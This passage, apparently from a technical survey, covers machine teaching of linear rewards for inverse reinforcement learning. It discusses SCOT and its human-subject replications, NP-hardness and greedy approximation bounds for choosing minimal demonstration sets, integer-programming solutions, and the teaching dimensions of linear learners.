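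Brown and Niekum conclude that SCOT greatly reduces the number of pairs a teacher needs compared with random sampling. The table supports a slightly different claim, that SCOT's pairs are better than the same number of random pairs. Measuring the reduction would require adding random pairs until the learner matched SCOT's 0.667 per cent, but the experiment stopped at 20 draws.

### Fixed budgets and other learners

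Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, reused SCOT to summarize an agent's behaviour for human users. They wanted summaries of a fixed size, so they stopped SCOT when it reached that size, or added random trajectories if it finished early. One test used 9 × 9 random grids like Brown and Niekum's, with five features worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100. But their learner, unlike Brown and Niekum's, used maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for a reward whose policy reproduces the feature counts of the demonstrations and makes as few other assumptions as possible.

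In one grid, SCOT selected six trajectories of four steps. From these, the maximum-entropy learner predicted the agent's action correctly in 91 per cent of the other cells. This is a partial replication, since SCOT's demonstrations also worked for a learner that Brown and Niekum's proofs don't cover. It is weaker evidence that SCOT finds the smallest set, because the size was fixed in advance. Lage and colleagues also gave the same six trajectories to a learner that copies actions from similar cells and infers no reward. It was right in 24 per cent of cells, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five actions.

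People did no better with SCOT's summary than with one designed for the copying learner. In the grid, participants were right 37 per cent of the time with SCOT's trajectories and 38 per cent with the other summary. Some said the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the colours of the cells.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested SCOT on people more directly. One of their three domains, a delivery robot, had 25,600 possible demonstrations, of which SCOT needed two. They showed 54 people either SCOT's demonstrations or the same number of less informative ones, then asked them to predict the robot's path in new situations. People gave the best path 61 per cent of the time after SCOT's demonstrations, 65 per cent after moderately informative ones and 67 per cent after the least informative. The differences were not significant, but the results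 show no sign of the advantage the theory predicts. People also tended to rate SCOT's demonstrations as less informative.

Lee and colleagues suspect that two or three demonstrations were too few for people, who can benefit from examples that a perfect reasoner would find redundant. In a second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations in each domain, always ending with the ones SCOT selected. Choosing examples that were visually simple and changed little from one to the next raised the share of correct answers on difficult tests from 31 to 45 per cent. Showing the demonstrations in order of increasing difficulty did not help overall. People who saw them in that order answered 34 per cent of the difficult tests correctly, compared with 46 per cent for people who saw only highly informative examples.

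In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), a teacher that assumed learners reason exactly also chose only one example, because it ruled out every other reward under consideration. People seemed to learn less well from that example than from optimal behaviour in randomly chosen environments. They did better than with the random choice when the teacher assumed they reason approximately, but the difference was not significant. The smallest set for an ideal learner therefore isn't clearly better for people than an ordinary set of demonstrations.

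Volume has nevertheless proved useful as a measure of difficulty for human learners. Lee and colleagues sorted test questions by the share of the weights that would lead to the correct path. When the share was large, a rough idea of the reward was enough, and people were right 89 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 68 per cent with a medium share and 36 per cent with a small one. The domains had only three weights, so the difficulties of measuring volume with many features did not arise.

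Later algorithms build on both methods. Larian and colleagues apply the greedy cover twice, first to select environments and then to select feedback within them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also aims for a minimal set of demonstrations, but uses a fully Bayesian framework to select the states and actions to show. The particle filter in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* again uses sampled weight vectors, and scores each one by how likely the learner is to hold that belief.

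When a demonstration gives a constraint, the particle filter assigns the same likelihood to all the vectors on the correct side of the boundary. On the wrong side, the likelihood falls exponentially with distance from the boundary, whereas the volume method would delete those vectors immediately. With the particle filter, the model can still include the belief of a person who has misread a demonstration, and the teacher can choose the next demonstration to correct that belief.

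## How hard the exact minimum is and how close the greedy choice comes

SCOT picks demonstrations greedily because no known algorithm finds the smallest cover quickly in every case. Set cover is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time (within a fixed power of the input's size) would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

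Brown and Niekum write the teaching problem as a set cover problem, so any set cover algorithm can also choose demonstrations. This doesn't show that teaching is hard, because easy problems can be written as set cover problems too. If every demonstration conveyed exactly one facet, for example, the smallest number of demonstrations needed would be the number of facets. A proof of hardness has to start from an arbitrary set cover problem and build a teaching problem whose smallest teaching set gives the smallest cover, so that a fast algorithm for teaching would also solve set cover fast.

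### Set cover written as teaching

Bharti and colleagues reduce set cover to the problem of teaching their learner, which copies a policy by scoring each action with a weighted sum of its features. They create one state for each set and one extreme ray for each element. The target action is the same in every state. Each alternative action in a state stands for one element of that state's set, and the target's features minus the alternative's give that element's ray. If a set has fewer elements than there are alternatives, the spare alternatives repeat one of its rays. Demonstrating a state therefore conveys exactly the rays of its set, so the smallest teaching set corresponds to the smallest cover.

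The construction works only if every ray is extreme, because a teacher can skip any ray that follows from the others. Bharti and colleagues place the rays around a circular cone, each pointing from the origin to (cos θ, sin θ, 10) for a different angle θ. As in their polygon tower, no ray is a sum of the others. The cone needs only three dimensions, so teaching is NP-hard with as few as three features.

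Their printed proof contains two slips, both easy to correct. It spaces the rays by dividing the full turn by the number of sets instead of the number of elements, and its indices leave out one element of each set that has two or more.

A set cover problem with six elements shows why the spacing matters. Let state A stand for the set {1, 3, 5}, state B for {2, 4, 6} and state C for {1, 2, 3, 4}. If the rays are spaced a third of a full turn apart, elements 1 and 4 share a ray, as do 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. State A alone would then convey all the rays, although no single set contains all six elements.

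The example works with the rays 60 degrees apart. Let the target action have features (0, 0, 0), and let the alternative for each element have the negative of its ray. Under the teacher's weights (0, 0, 1), the target action scores 0 and every alternative scores −10. Suppose the teacher shows A and C, which leave out element 6, whose ray is (1, 0, 10). The learner may choose the weights (−15, 0, 1). These make the target action best in A and C, but in B they give the alternative for element 6 a score of 15 − 10 = 5, so the learner picks it. Showing A and B rules out such mistakes. No single state is enough, so the minimum is two.

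### From copied policies to rewards

Bharti and colleagues do not treat learners that infer rewards, but their hardness proof extends easily to them. Such a learner compares actions by their Q-values. If the discount factor is 0, the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward, w·φ(s, a), which is also the score that the policy learner uses. The two teaching problems are then the same, so the construction proves that both are NP-hard.

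This argument works only if the reward depends on the action as well as the state, as it does in the work of Larian and colleagues. If the reward depends on the state alone, as in Brown and Niekum's work, then with a discount of 0 all actions in a state have the same Q-value, so every policy is optimal and there is nothing to teach.

The problem is hard even without the unusual discount. If every action ends the episode, the Q-value equals the immediate reward for any discount factor. If rewards depend only on the state, each action can lead to its own terminal cell, which has the features that the construction gave the action. Each difference between two Q-values is then γ times the old difference, so its ray keeps the same direction when γ is positive. Choosing the fewest demonstrations is therefore NP-hard in Brown and Niekum's setting too, for any discount factor above 0.

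The result covers several versions of the problem. Each episode in the construction contains only one decision, so counting state-action pairs is the same as counting trajectories. There is also no later behaviour for the learner to know about, so the teacher's calculation agrees with what a consistent learner infers. Allowing a small policy loss ε does not make the problem easier. A wrong action loses 10, so with n equally likely starting states, a learner that errs in one of them has an average loss of at least 10/n, and any ε below that leaves the problem unchanged.

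NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a particular task is difficult. The environments in the proof are artificial, and nobody has shown that the smallest teaching sets are hard to find for grids like the ones in Brown and Niekum's experiments.

### Problems with an easy minimum

With two features, a class that has an interior has at most two facets. If it has two, the teacher checks whether any single demonstration conveys both, and if none does, the minimum is two.

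A small minimum is easy to confirm with any number of features. In the delivery task that Lee, Admoni and Simmons used, SCOT chose two of 25,600 possible demonstrations. Two is the minimum if no single demonstration is enough, which can be checked in one pass through the list. The search becomes impractical as the minimum grows, since a 9 × 9 grid with one candidate demonstration per cell has about 1.9 trillion sets of ten.

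This check is easy because the teacher has only one target. In non-clashing teaching, a model from learning theory, the teacher plans the examples for all the concepts in a class together. For any two concepts, at least one of the examples chosen for either must fit only one of the two. This model needs the fewest examples of any model that presents all examples at once and rules out secret codes between teacher and learner. But *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) shows that it is NP-hard even to decide whether one example per concept is enough.

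A small number of facets also makes the minimum easy to find. A computer can go through every subset of the facets and record the fewest demonstrations that convey each one. The work doubles with each additional facet, but twenty facets have only about a million subsets, so this takes little time even with thousands of candidates.

The problem is also easy if no demonstration conveys more than two facets, even when there are many facets. This is always the case when each demonstration is a single state-action pair and there are three actions, since each action has only two alternatives. If each facet is a point and each demonstration that conveys two facets is a line joining them, the teacher needs the fewest lines that touch every point, which is the edge-cover problem. A fast algorithm finds the largest group of lines that share no points, and the teacher then adds one demonstration for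 each remaining point. The minimum is the number of facets minus the number of lines in that group.

Suppose there are four facets, and three demonstrations convey {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The largest group of demonstrations that share no facets is {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the minimum is 4 − 2 = 2. Each demonstration conveys two facets, so a greedy teacher may start with {2, 3}. It then needs both of the others and ends up with three.

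Set cover is NP-hard once sets may have three elements, so a teacher who shows single state-action pairs faces a problem that is hard in the worst case even with only four actions.

Some larger problems are easy because certain demonstrations are indispensable. If only one demonstration conveys a facet, every teaching set must contain that demonstration, so the teacher can include it first and cross off every facet it conveys. This rule solves the polygon tower of Bharti and colleagues. Its states are the numbers from 2 to n, and state s conveys s rays at equal angles. State 6 conveys every ray that states 2 and 3 convey, so the teacher can skip those two. The minimum teaching set consists of the states that divide no larger state in the tower, which for n = 6 are 4, 5 and 6.

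Bharti and colleagues tested the greedy method on towers of twelve sizes, up to n = 44, and it found the minimum every time. This is weak evidence that greedy selection is good in general, because on a tower the method must find the minimum, since a state that divides a larger one always conveys fewer new rays than some indispensable state.

### How many extra demonstrations greedy selection can cost

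The greedy method can use more states than necessary, as it does on the six-element example. State C conveys four new facets, while A and B convey three each, so the greedy teacher picks C first. Facets 5 and 6 remain, and no single state conveys both, so the teacher must also show A and B, which would have been enough without C.

The greedy method never uses more than H(m) times the minimum number of demonstrations, where m is the largest number of facets that any one demonstration conveys and H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

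The proof gives each facet a weight. If a greedy choice conveys four new facets, each of them gets a weight of 1/4, so the weights of all the facets add up to the number of demonstrations in the greedy set. Let d be any demonstration in the smallest teaching set, with its facets listed in the order in which the greedy method covers them. Just before the greedy method covers the jth facet from the end of this list, at least j of d's facets are uncovered, so choosing d would convey at least j new facets. The greedy choice conveys at least as many, so that facet's weight is at most 1/j. The weights of d's facets therefore add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m = H(m). Since every facet belongs to some demonstration in the smallest set, the greedy set has at most H(m) times as many demonstrations.

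In the example, m is 4 and H(4) is about 2.08, so the greedy method needs at most four demonstrations by the bound, and it uses three. In the problem with {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the bound is H(2) = 1.5, and the greedy method reaches it exactly if it breaks the initial tie by choosing {2, 3}.

A single state-action pair conveys at most |A| − 1 facets, so H(|A| − 1) bounds the ratio when each demonstration is a single pair. Bharti and colleagues give the ratio as log(|A| − 1), which is too small. With two actions, this expression is 0, which would mean the greedy method needs no demonstrations. With five actions, the natural logarithm gives 1.39, which allows at most 2.77 demonstrations in the six-element example, but the greedy method uses three. Adding 1 to the natural logarithm corrects their corollary, because H(m) is at most 1 + ln m.

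In Brown and Niekum's experiment on random 9 × 9 grids, each demonstration was one pair with three alternatives, so the corrected bound on the ratio is H(3), or about 1.83. SCOT selected 17.16 pairs on average, so the smallest cover of its list of constraints had at least about 9.4 pairs on average. The volume method, with ten million samples, selected only 8.45 on average, so on some grids it chose too few pairs to cover the list.

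Longer demonstrations weaken the bound because they can convey more facets. A four-step trajectory with four actions to choose from at each step can convey up to twelve, which makes the bound H(12), or about 3.1. The bound also applies only to covering the teacher's list of constraints. A consistent learner may need more single state-action pairs than the smallest cover of that list contains.

A teacher can often improve a greedy set by going back through it and dropping any demonstration whose facets the others already convey. In the six-element example this removes C and leaves the minimum, but it doesn't always help. Suppose there are 30 facets and two demonstrations that convey 15 each, with no overlap. Four other demonstrations, which also don't overlap with each other, convey 16, 8, 4 and 2 facets, and each takes half of its facets from either group of 15. The greedy method picks the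 16 first. That leaves seven facets in each group, so it picks the 8 next, and then the 4 and the 2 for the same reason. It ends with four demonstrations, none of them redundant, when the two that convey 15 each would be enough.

### What the factor 1 − 1/e guarantees

Brown and Niekum make a stronger claim for SCOT, that it is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. This can't be literally true, because no teaching set is smaller than the minimum. If they mean that SCOT uses at most 1/0.63, or about 1.58, times the minimum, the problem with 30 facets is a counterexample, because the greedy method uses twice the minimum there.

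The factor of 1 − 1/e applies to a different problem, in which the teacher has a fixed number of demonstrations k and wants to convey as many facets as possible. Brown and Niekum's one-line proof relies on submodularity, the property that a demonstration adds less the more the learner has already seen. When k is fixed, that property does give the factor. At every step, adding all k demonstrations from the best set would close the gap between the greedy set and the best set, so at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The greedy set therefore conveys at least 63 per cent as many facets as the best set of the same size.

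If k is the minimum for the whole class, a greedy teacher who stops after k demonstrations has thus conveyed at least 63 per cent of the facets. In the six-element example, the teacher has conveyed five of the six. The same argument bounds the number of demonstrations the greedy method needs. After k ln F steps, where F is the number of facets, at most one facet remains, so the total is at most about ln F times the minimum. The logarithm comes from covering the last few facets.

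Cakmak and Lopes apply the factor 1 − 1/e to the right kind of problem, but their formula has the wrong sign. They define G as the negative of the share of weights that the demonstrations leave possible, and they state that G for the greedy set is at least 1 − 1/e times G for the best set. If the best set leaves 2 per cent, its G is −0.02, and the inequality requires the greedy set to leave at most 1.3 per cent. That is impossible, because no set can leave less than the best one. The theorem they cite requires a quantity that starts at zero and grows as demonstrations are added.

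The guarantee applies to the share of weights that the demonstrations remove. If the best set of k demonstrations removes 98 per cent of the weights, the greedy set of the same size removes at least 0.63 × 98, or about 62 per cent. It may therefore leave 38 per cent where the best set leaves 2. By the same argument, a greedy teacher may need about 4.6k demonstrations to guarantee removing 97 per cent.

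For small sets the guarantee is better, because (1 − 1/k)ᵏ is 0.25 for two demonstrations and 0 for one. In the two navigation tasks where Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm chose a single trajectory, that trajectory was the best available, apart from sampling error. The guarantee assumes the teacher finds the best next demonstration at each step. Cakmak and Lopes note that a teacher with a stochastic policy may miss it, but that the loss is small if the demonstration it gives is nearly as good.

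### The logarithmic limit

The bound on the greedy method grows with the logarithm of the number of facets a demonstration can convey, and hardness results for set cover limit how much any polynomial-time algorithm can improve on it. Carsten Lund and Mihalis Yannakakis found the first such limit in 1994, when they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below a quarter of log n for n elements (Melder, 2021, *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*). Uriel Feige raised the limit to essentially ln n in 1998. Both results rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, removed the extra assumption by proving that it is NP-hard to guarantee a ratio of (1 − α) ln n for any α above 0.

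The proof starts from logical formulas for which it is NP-hard to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them. Dinur and Steurer turn each formula into a set cover problem made of many blocks of elements. Each block can be cut into k pieces in many ways, and the k pieces of any one cut cover the block. Pieces from different cuts overlap almost as if they were drawn at random, so each new piece covers only about 1/k of what is left. Covering a block of m elements with pieces from different cuts therefore takes close to k ln m pieces.

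If the formula has a satisfying assignment, that assignment picks pieces of the same cut in every block, so a small cover exists. If it has none, every cover is larger by a factor close to ln n. An algorithm that guaranteed a better ratio could tell the two cases apart and so solve an NP-hard problem.

This limit also applies to teaching, because the circular cone turns n elements into n facets without changing the size of the smallest set. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time teacher can guarantee a teaching set smaller than (1 − α) ln F times the minimum for every problem with F facets, even with three features. Dinur and Steurer show that, under a stronger assumption, reaching the ratio (1 − α) ln n takes time exponential in a power of n, where the exponent of n grows in proportion to α.

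The limit is consistent with the ratio of 1.83 for single pairs with four actions. In the hard problems, the number of facets that one demonstration conveys grows with the size of the problem, so the number of actions grows too. With four actions, the ratio stays at 1.83 however many facets there are.

### Finding the exact minimum with integer programming

These limits apply to algorithms that must be fast on every problem. A teacher with one task can instead use an integer programming solver for the cover step, which finds the true minimum but may take a long time. Bharti and colleagues point out that the cover step is the only hard part of their method, since linear programs find the extreme rays efficiently. It is also the only hard part of SCOT, for the same reason.

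The program has a variable for each candidate demonstration, which is 1 if the teacher shows it and 0 otherwise. It minimises the sum of these variables. For each facet, one inequality requires the teacher to show at least one demonstration that conveys that facet. In the six-element example, the program minimises x_A + x_B + x_C. Facet 1 gives x_A + x_C ≥ 1, facet 5 gives x_A ≥ 1, and facet 6 gives x_B ≥ 1. The last two inequalities force the sum to be at least 2, and setting x_A = x_B = 1 and x_C = 0 satisfies all six, so the minimum is 2.

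Solvers begin with the relaxation, which is the same integer program with fractions allowed. It is an ordinary linear program and quick to solve, and its optimal value is never above the true minimum. For example, if three demonstrations convey {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the relaxation's optimal solution uses half of each, for a total of 1.5. The true minimum is a whole number, so it must be at least 2, and any two of the demonstrations are enough. If the relaxation's optimal solution consists of whole numbers, it is already a smallest set.

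If the relaxation's solution contains fractional values, the solver picks a demonstration with such a value and splits the problem into two cases, one that includes it and one that excludes it. The solver then solves the relaxation of each case and drops any case whose value, rounded up, is at least the size of the smallest set found so far. The number of cases can grow exponentially. The solver can shrink the problem beforehand by including the indispensable demonstrations and discarding any demonstration whose facets are all conveyed by another one.

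A 9 × 9 grid with one candidate per cell gives a program with 81 variables and at most 243 inequalities, which is small for a modern solver. A solver may not find the exact minimum when there are thousands of states with many facets each, or when a stochastic teacher generates many runs from every state. Even then, the relaxation can show that a greedy set is optimal. If SCOT selects 17 pairs and the relaxation gives 16.2, no smaller set exists. If the relaxation gives 12, the greedy set has at most five more pairs than the minimum, a tighter limit than the 1.83 ratio provides.

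## Predicting how many demonstrations a linear reward needs

A teacher can estimate the size of the smallest teaching set without solving a set cover problem. The minimum number of demonstrations lies between F/m and F, where F is the number of facets of the behavioural equivalence class and m is the largest number of facets that any one demonstration conveys. She can compute F quickly with linear programs.

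### Bounds from the number of facets

Each demonstration conveys at most m facets, so conveying all F facets takes at least F/m demonstrations. It never takes more than F, because a teacher can pick one demonstration for each facet. The greedy method also uses at most F, because each demonstration it picks conveys at least one new facet.

If m is unknown, the teacher can replace it with the limit set by the number of actions, which is |A| − 1 for a single state-action pair and h × (|A| − 1) for a trajectory of h steps.

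The proofs assume that the learner enforces the constraints the teacher calculates, which is how Brown and Niekum use their half-space assumption. The proofs also assume that the teacher can show every facet and that the class has an interior, since otherwise the list of facets is not unique. F demonstrations are enough for any consistent learner if they are complete trajectories, but for single pairs the estimate can be too low, as it is for "down from the top right" in the six-cell grid.

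With trajectories, the grid teacher with weights (−1, −3) has F = 2 and m = 2, so the limits put her minimum at one or two, and the actual minimum is one. The teacher with weights (−1, −2) also has two facets, but none of her trajectories conveys both. Her m is therefore 1, both limits are two, and she needs exactly two trajectories.

The limits can also be far apart. The largest polygon tower that Bharti and colleagues tested, with n = 44, has 604 extreme rays, and its most informative state conveys 44 of them, so the minimum is between 14 and 604. The tower has only 43 states, which lowers the upper limit to 43, and the true minimum is 22.

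F is at least k, the number of features, if every non-zero weight vector makes some policies earn a higher return than others. With fewer than k constraints, some non-zero weight vector w would have w·n = 0 for every constraint, so both w and −w would belong to the class. The teacher's policy would then be optimal under a reward and also under its opposite, which is possible only if every policy earns the same return under that reward. Under this condition, the teacher therefore needs at least k/m demonstrations.

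F can be much larger than k. On Brown and Niekum's random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, SCOT selected 17.16 state-action pairs on average. Each pair conveyed one to three new constraints, so SCOT had to cover between 17 and 51 constraints on average.

### From two features to three

With two features, F is at most 2, so two demonstrations are enough for any number of states, as in the diamond game. This limit holds only if the class has an interior. If a tie reduces the class to a single ray, describing the ray takes three half-planes, and a teacher whose demonstrations each convey only one half-plane needs three demonstrations.

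With three features, F has no such limit, as in the polygon tower. A small change to the circular cone in Bharti and colleagues' hardness proof gives an example in which the teacher has to demonstrate every state.

Suppose there are n states, with n at least 3. In each, the agent receives an offer, accepts or declines it, and the episode ends. Declining has the features (0, 0, 0). Accepting in state j has the features (cos θⱼ, sin θⱼ, 1), where θⱼ = 2πj/n, so the states are spread evenly around a circle. The teacher's weights are (0, 0, 1). Accepting is therefore worth 1 to her in every state, and she always accepts. Her demonstration in state j gives the learner one constraint:

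w₁ cos θⱼ + w₂ sin θⱼ + w₃ ≥ 0.

Adding all n constraints cancels the cosines and sines and leaves w₃ ≥ 0. If w₃ = 0, the other two weights must also be 0. Every other vector in the class can be scaled so that w₃ = 1, which turns the class into a region in the plane of w₁ and w₂. Each constraint cuts this plane along a line at distance 1 from the origin. The n lines form a regular n-sided polygon around the circle of radius 1, with the teacher's weights at its centre.

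Each state gives one side of the polygon, so F = n and m = 1, and the minimum is n. The teacher can't leave out any state, because if she omits state j, the learner may settle on the weights (−c cos θⱼ, −c sin θⱼ, 1), with c slightly greater than 1. Accepting in state j is then worth 1 − c, which is negative, so the learner declines. Accepting is worth 1 − c cos(2π/n) in the two neighbouring states and at least that much in all the others, so it is still positive in all of them if c is close enough to 1. With ten states, any c between 1 and 1.236 works.

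A million such states would therefore take a million demonstrations, although the reward has only three weights. Knowing that the reward is linear does not reduce the number of demonstrations this teacher needs.

### What tolerance buys

If the teacher can accept a learner whose weights are slightly wrong, she can show only p evenly spaced states out of a very large number. The learner's region is then a regular polygon with p sides around the unit circle, and its corners are at a distance of 1/cos(π/p) from the centre. They overshoot the circle by 5.1 per cent for 10 sides and 0.05 per cent for 100, and the overshoot is roughly π²/(2p²) when p is large. With 23 demonstrations, it is less than 1 per cent.

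These percentages are distances in weight space, not policy loss, which shrinks more slowly. A learner at a corner of the polygon declines the offers in all the states between two neighbouring demonstrated ones. These are about 1/p of all states, and each refusal loses the full value of 1. If every state is equally likely as a start, the average loss is up to about 0.1 after ten demonstrations and up to about 0.01 after a hundred. The same increase in demonstrations cuts the error in the weights by a factor of a hundred.

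If the tolerance applies to each state separately, as in the alignment tests of Brown, Schneider and colleagues, the teacher still needs all n demonstrations for any tolerance below 1, because the learner may lose 1 in any state the teacher leaves out.

Tolerance in weight space also helps less when there are more features. In the same example with eight features, the constraints surround a sphere in seven-dimensional space instead of a circle. One demonstration keeps the overshoot below 1 per cent only in directions within about eight degrees of its own. Those directions cover about 1.2 millionths of the sphere, so the teacher needs more than 800,000 demonstrations. These examples are worst cases, because the environment contains an offer in every direction. An environment with few facets needs few demonstrations even without tolerance.

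### Learners that settle on one answer

All these numbers are for a learner that may choose any reward consistent with the demonstrations. Most machine learning algorithms instead pick one answer by optimisation, and a teacher who knows the algorithm can exploit this. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) calculated the teaching dimension for ridge regression, which predicts a number, and for support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Each algorithm minimises its total error on the examples plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the penalty's strength.

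The table gives the teaching dimension for a non-zero target w*. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the offset is a constant that some versions add to the score. The first two columns of numbers apply when the teacher wants the learner to have the exact weights. The last two apply when the teacher only wants the right boundary between the classes, which ridge regression doesn't have.

| Learner | Exact weights | Exact weights and offset | Boundary | Boundary with offset |
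|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| SVM | ⌈λ‖w*‖²⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖w*‖²/0.2785⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/0.557⌉ | 1 | 2 |

For the SVM and logistic regression with an offset, the numbers for exact weights are the sizes of the sets Liu and Zhu construct, which may be one example larger than necessary.

A threshold on a line shows why a learner that optimises can need far fewer examples than one that is only consistent with them. Suppose the target is 0.3 and the teacher shows 0.2 with a negative label and 0.4 with a positive one. A consistent learner may put the threshold anywhere between the two. Any finite set of examples leaves such a gap, so the consistent learner's teaching dimension for an exact threshold is infinite. An SVM puts the threshold in the middle of the gap, so it finds 0.3 exactly from these two examples.

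Liu and Zhu write that any distance from the threshold works if it is the same on both sides, which is true of an SVM that must classify every example correctly. For the penalised SVM in the table, the distance must be at least √(λ/2), because with closer examples a whole range of thresholds gives the same lowest total. When λ is 0.02, the examples at 0.2 and 0.4 are just far enough apart.

Teaching the exact weights can take more examples, because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero and each example offsets only part of that effect. The examples' contributions must add up to λ‖w*‖². One example contributes at most 1 for an SVM and at most 0.2785 for logistic regression. With λ = 0.1 and a target vector of length 10, the SVM needs 10 examples and logistic regression needs 36. A shorter vector in the same direction gives the same boundary, so a teacher who cares only about the boundary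 can choose one short enough to teach with a single example.

The numbers in the table don't depend on the number of features, because the penalty determines the weights in every direction that the examples leave open. Without a penalty, a learner needs at least as many examples as it has features, as a lower bound proved by Liu and Zhu implies. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the perceptron, a linear classifier without a penalty, can be taught d features with d + 1 examples, all with positive labels. The first d − 1 are perpendicular to the target vector and to one another, the next points in the direction opposite to their sum, and the last is the target vector itself. If the learner's weights had any component along one of the perpendicular examples, the learner would misclassify at least one of the first d examples. Only multiples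 of the target remain, and the last example rules out the negative ones.

The same study covers kernels, which let a linear learner use many combinations of its inputs as features without listing them. With a polynomial kernel, the number of examples still grows in proportion to the number of features. For instance, ten inputs with a kernel of degree three give 220 features. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and no finite set of examples teaches it exactly. But if the learner's expected loss may differ from the target's by up to ε, and the data meet certain smoothness conditions, d^O(log²(1/ε)) examples are enough for d inputs.

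Some reward learners also pick one answer by optimisation. The one Ng and Russell proposed in 2000, for example, chooses the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Suppose the learner in the offers example considers weight vectors of length 1 and chooses the one that maximises the smallest gap between accepting and declining in the demonstrated states. If the teacher shows the states at 0 and 180 degrees, the two gaps are w₃ + w₁ and w₃ − w₁. The smaller one can't exceed w₃, which is at most 1, so the learner chooses (0, 0, 1), the teacher's own weights. Two demonstrations are therefore enough, however many states there are. If n is odd, one is enough, because after seeing only the state at 0 degrees, the learner chooses a multiple of (1, 0, 1) and accepts everywhere except at 180 degrees, where there is no state.

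This saving depends on the units of the features. If the third feature is 0.1 instead of 1, the learner that has seen one demonstration chooses a multiple of (1, 0, 0.1) and declines about half of the offers. The number of facets is the same in either unit, so a teacher who doesn't know the learner's algorithm and its units can rely on F but not on the smaller numbers.

### Invented and available examples

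The teacher in Liu and Zhu's work can construct any example. They mention teachers who must choose from a finite pool, but do not study them. Their set for ridge regression depends on the freedom to construct examples, because it needs a label that the target would not give. The point (1, 4) for the line y = 2x, from the earlier example, follows their construction.

Kumar and colleagues show that a teacher who can choose any label can teach a perceptron a threshold exactly with two examples, both at the threshold, one labeled positive and one negative. If the teacher may give only true labels, the perceptron behaves like a consistent learner and its teaching dimension is infinite again. Even a teacher who can choose any label may not be able to construct every feature vector, so the result for polynomial kernels assumes that enough inputs exist whose feature vectors are perpendicular to the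 target.

A reward teacher who always acts optimally has much less freedom. She can't give a false label, and the environment determines which differences in feature counts she can show. In the grid, when her weights are (−1, −3), none of her optimal actions sets an upper limit on how bad grey is. A second grid would add feature-count differences in new directions.

If the teacher could invent comparisons, k of them would be enough to teach any reward with k features to any tolerance in weight space. She would choose comparisons whose planes form a narrow cone around her weight vector. In the grid, one comparison would show that grey is at least 2.99 times as bad as white, and another that it is at most 3.01 times as bad. Fewer than k comparisons can't do this, because they leave some vector w and its opposite both possible. The minimum number of invented comparisons is therefore k, whereas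 the minimum number of available demonstrations can be as large as the number of states.

Preference comparisons fall between the two. The teacher shows two trajectories and says which is better, and with a linear reward each comparison gives one half-space constraint on the weights. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that the information a learner needs grows at least linearly with the number of features. They measure success by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights the learner considers possible. The share of directions close to the target shrinks exponentially as features are added, and a comparison that halves the remaining possibilities gives the learner only one bit.

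For an alignment of 0.8 with 30 features, Mirenzi and Admoni's formula gives a minimum of about 7 bits, so a learner that chooses its own questions needs at least 7 rounds on average. They call this bound loose, and in their simulations such a learner needed about 1.6 rounds per feature, or 48 in this case. An informed teacher needed about 0.8 per feature, or 24, but it could use any direction as a comparison, whether or not two trajectories in a real task could produce it.

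In a real environment, the teacher can compare only trajectories that exist there, but she can include suboptimal ones. This can teach more than any set of optimal demonstrations. From the top-right cell of the grid, let the teacher with weights (−1, −3) compare the short route through the grey cell, which returns −4.51, with bumping into the wall once and then taking the detour, which returns −4.6856. She prefers the short route, and her preference gives the learner the constraint

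w₁ ≥ 3.195w₀,

so grey is at most 3.195 times as bad as white. If she also prefers the detour to the short route, the learner knows that grey is between 2.539 and 3.195 times as bad. These two comparisons leave a wedge of 4.1 degrees, whereas demonstrating the optimal action in every cell leaves one of 21.5 degrees.

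## Deciding whether to teach the reward or the policy

A teacher who wants certain behaviour from a learner can teach a reward, or she can teach the policy directly by having the learner copy her actions, which researchers call behaviour cloning. The usual argument against copying is that it doesn't carry over to new situations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a learner that watches an expert drive through a city. If it copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but if it infers a reward, it learns which features of a route matter to the expert and can plan routes through streets the expert never took.

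Rewards should therefore take far fewer demonstrations to teach. The argument has four steps:

1. A learner that stores a separate action for each state learns nothing about one state from another, so the teacher has to show it every state.
2. A linear reward has only a few weights, but they assign a reward to every state, including those the learner has never seen.
3. A learner that knows where each action leads can plan, and so work out the best action in every state from the weights.
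4. The teacher therefore needs only enough demonstrations to fix the weights, however many states there are.

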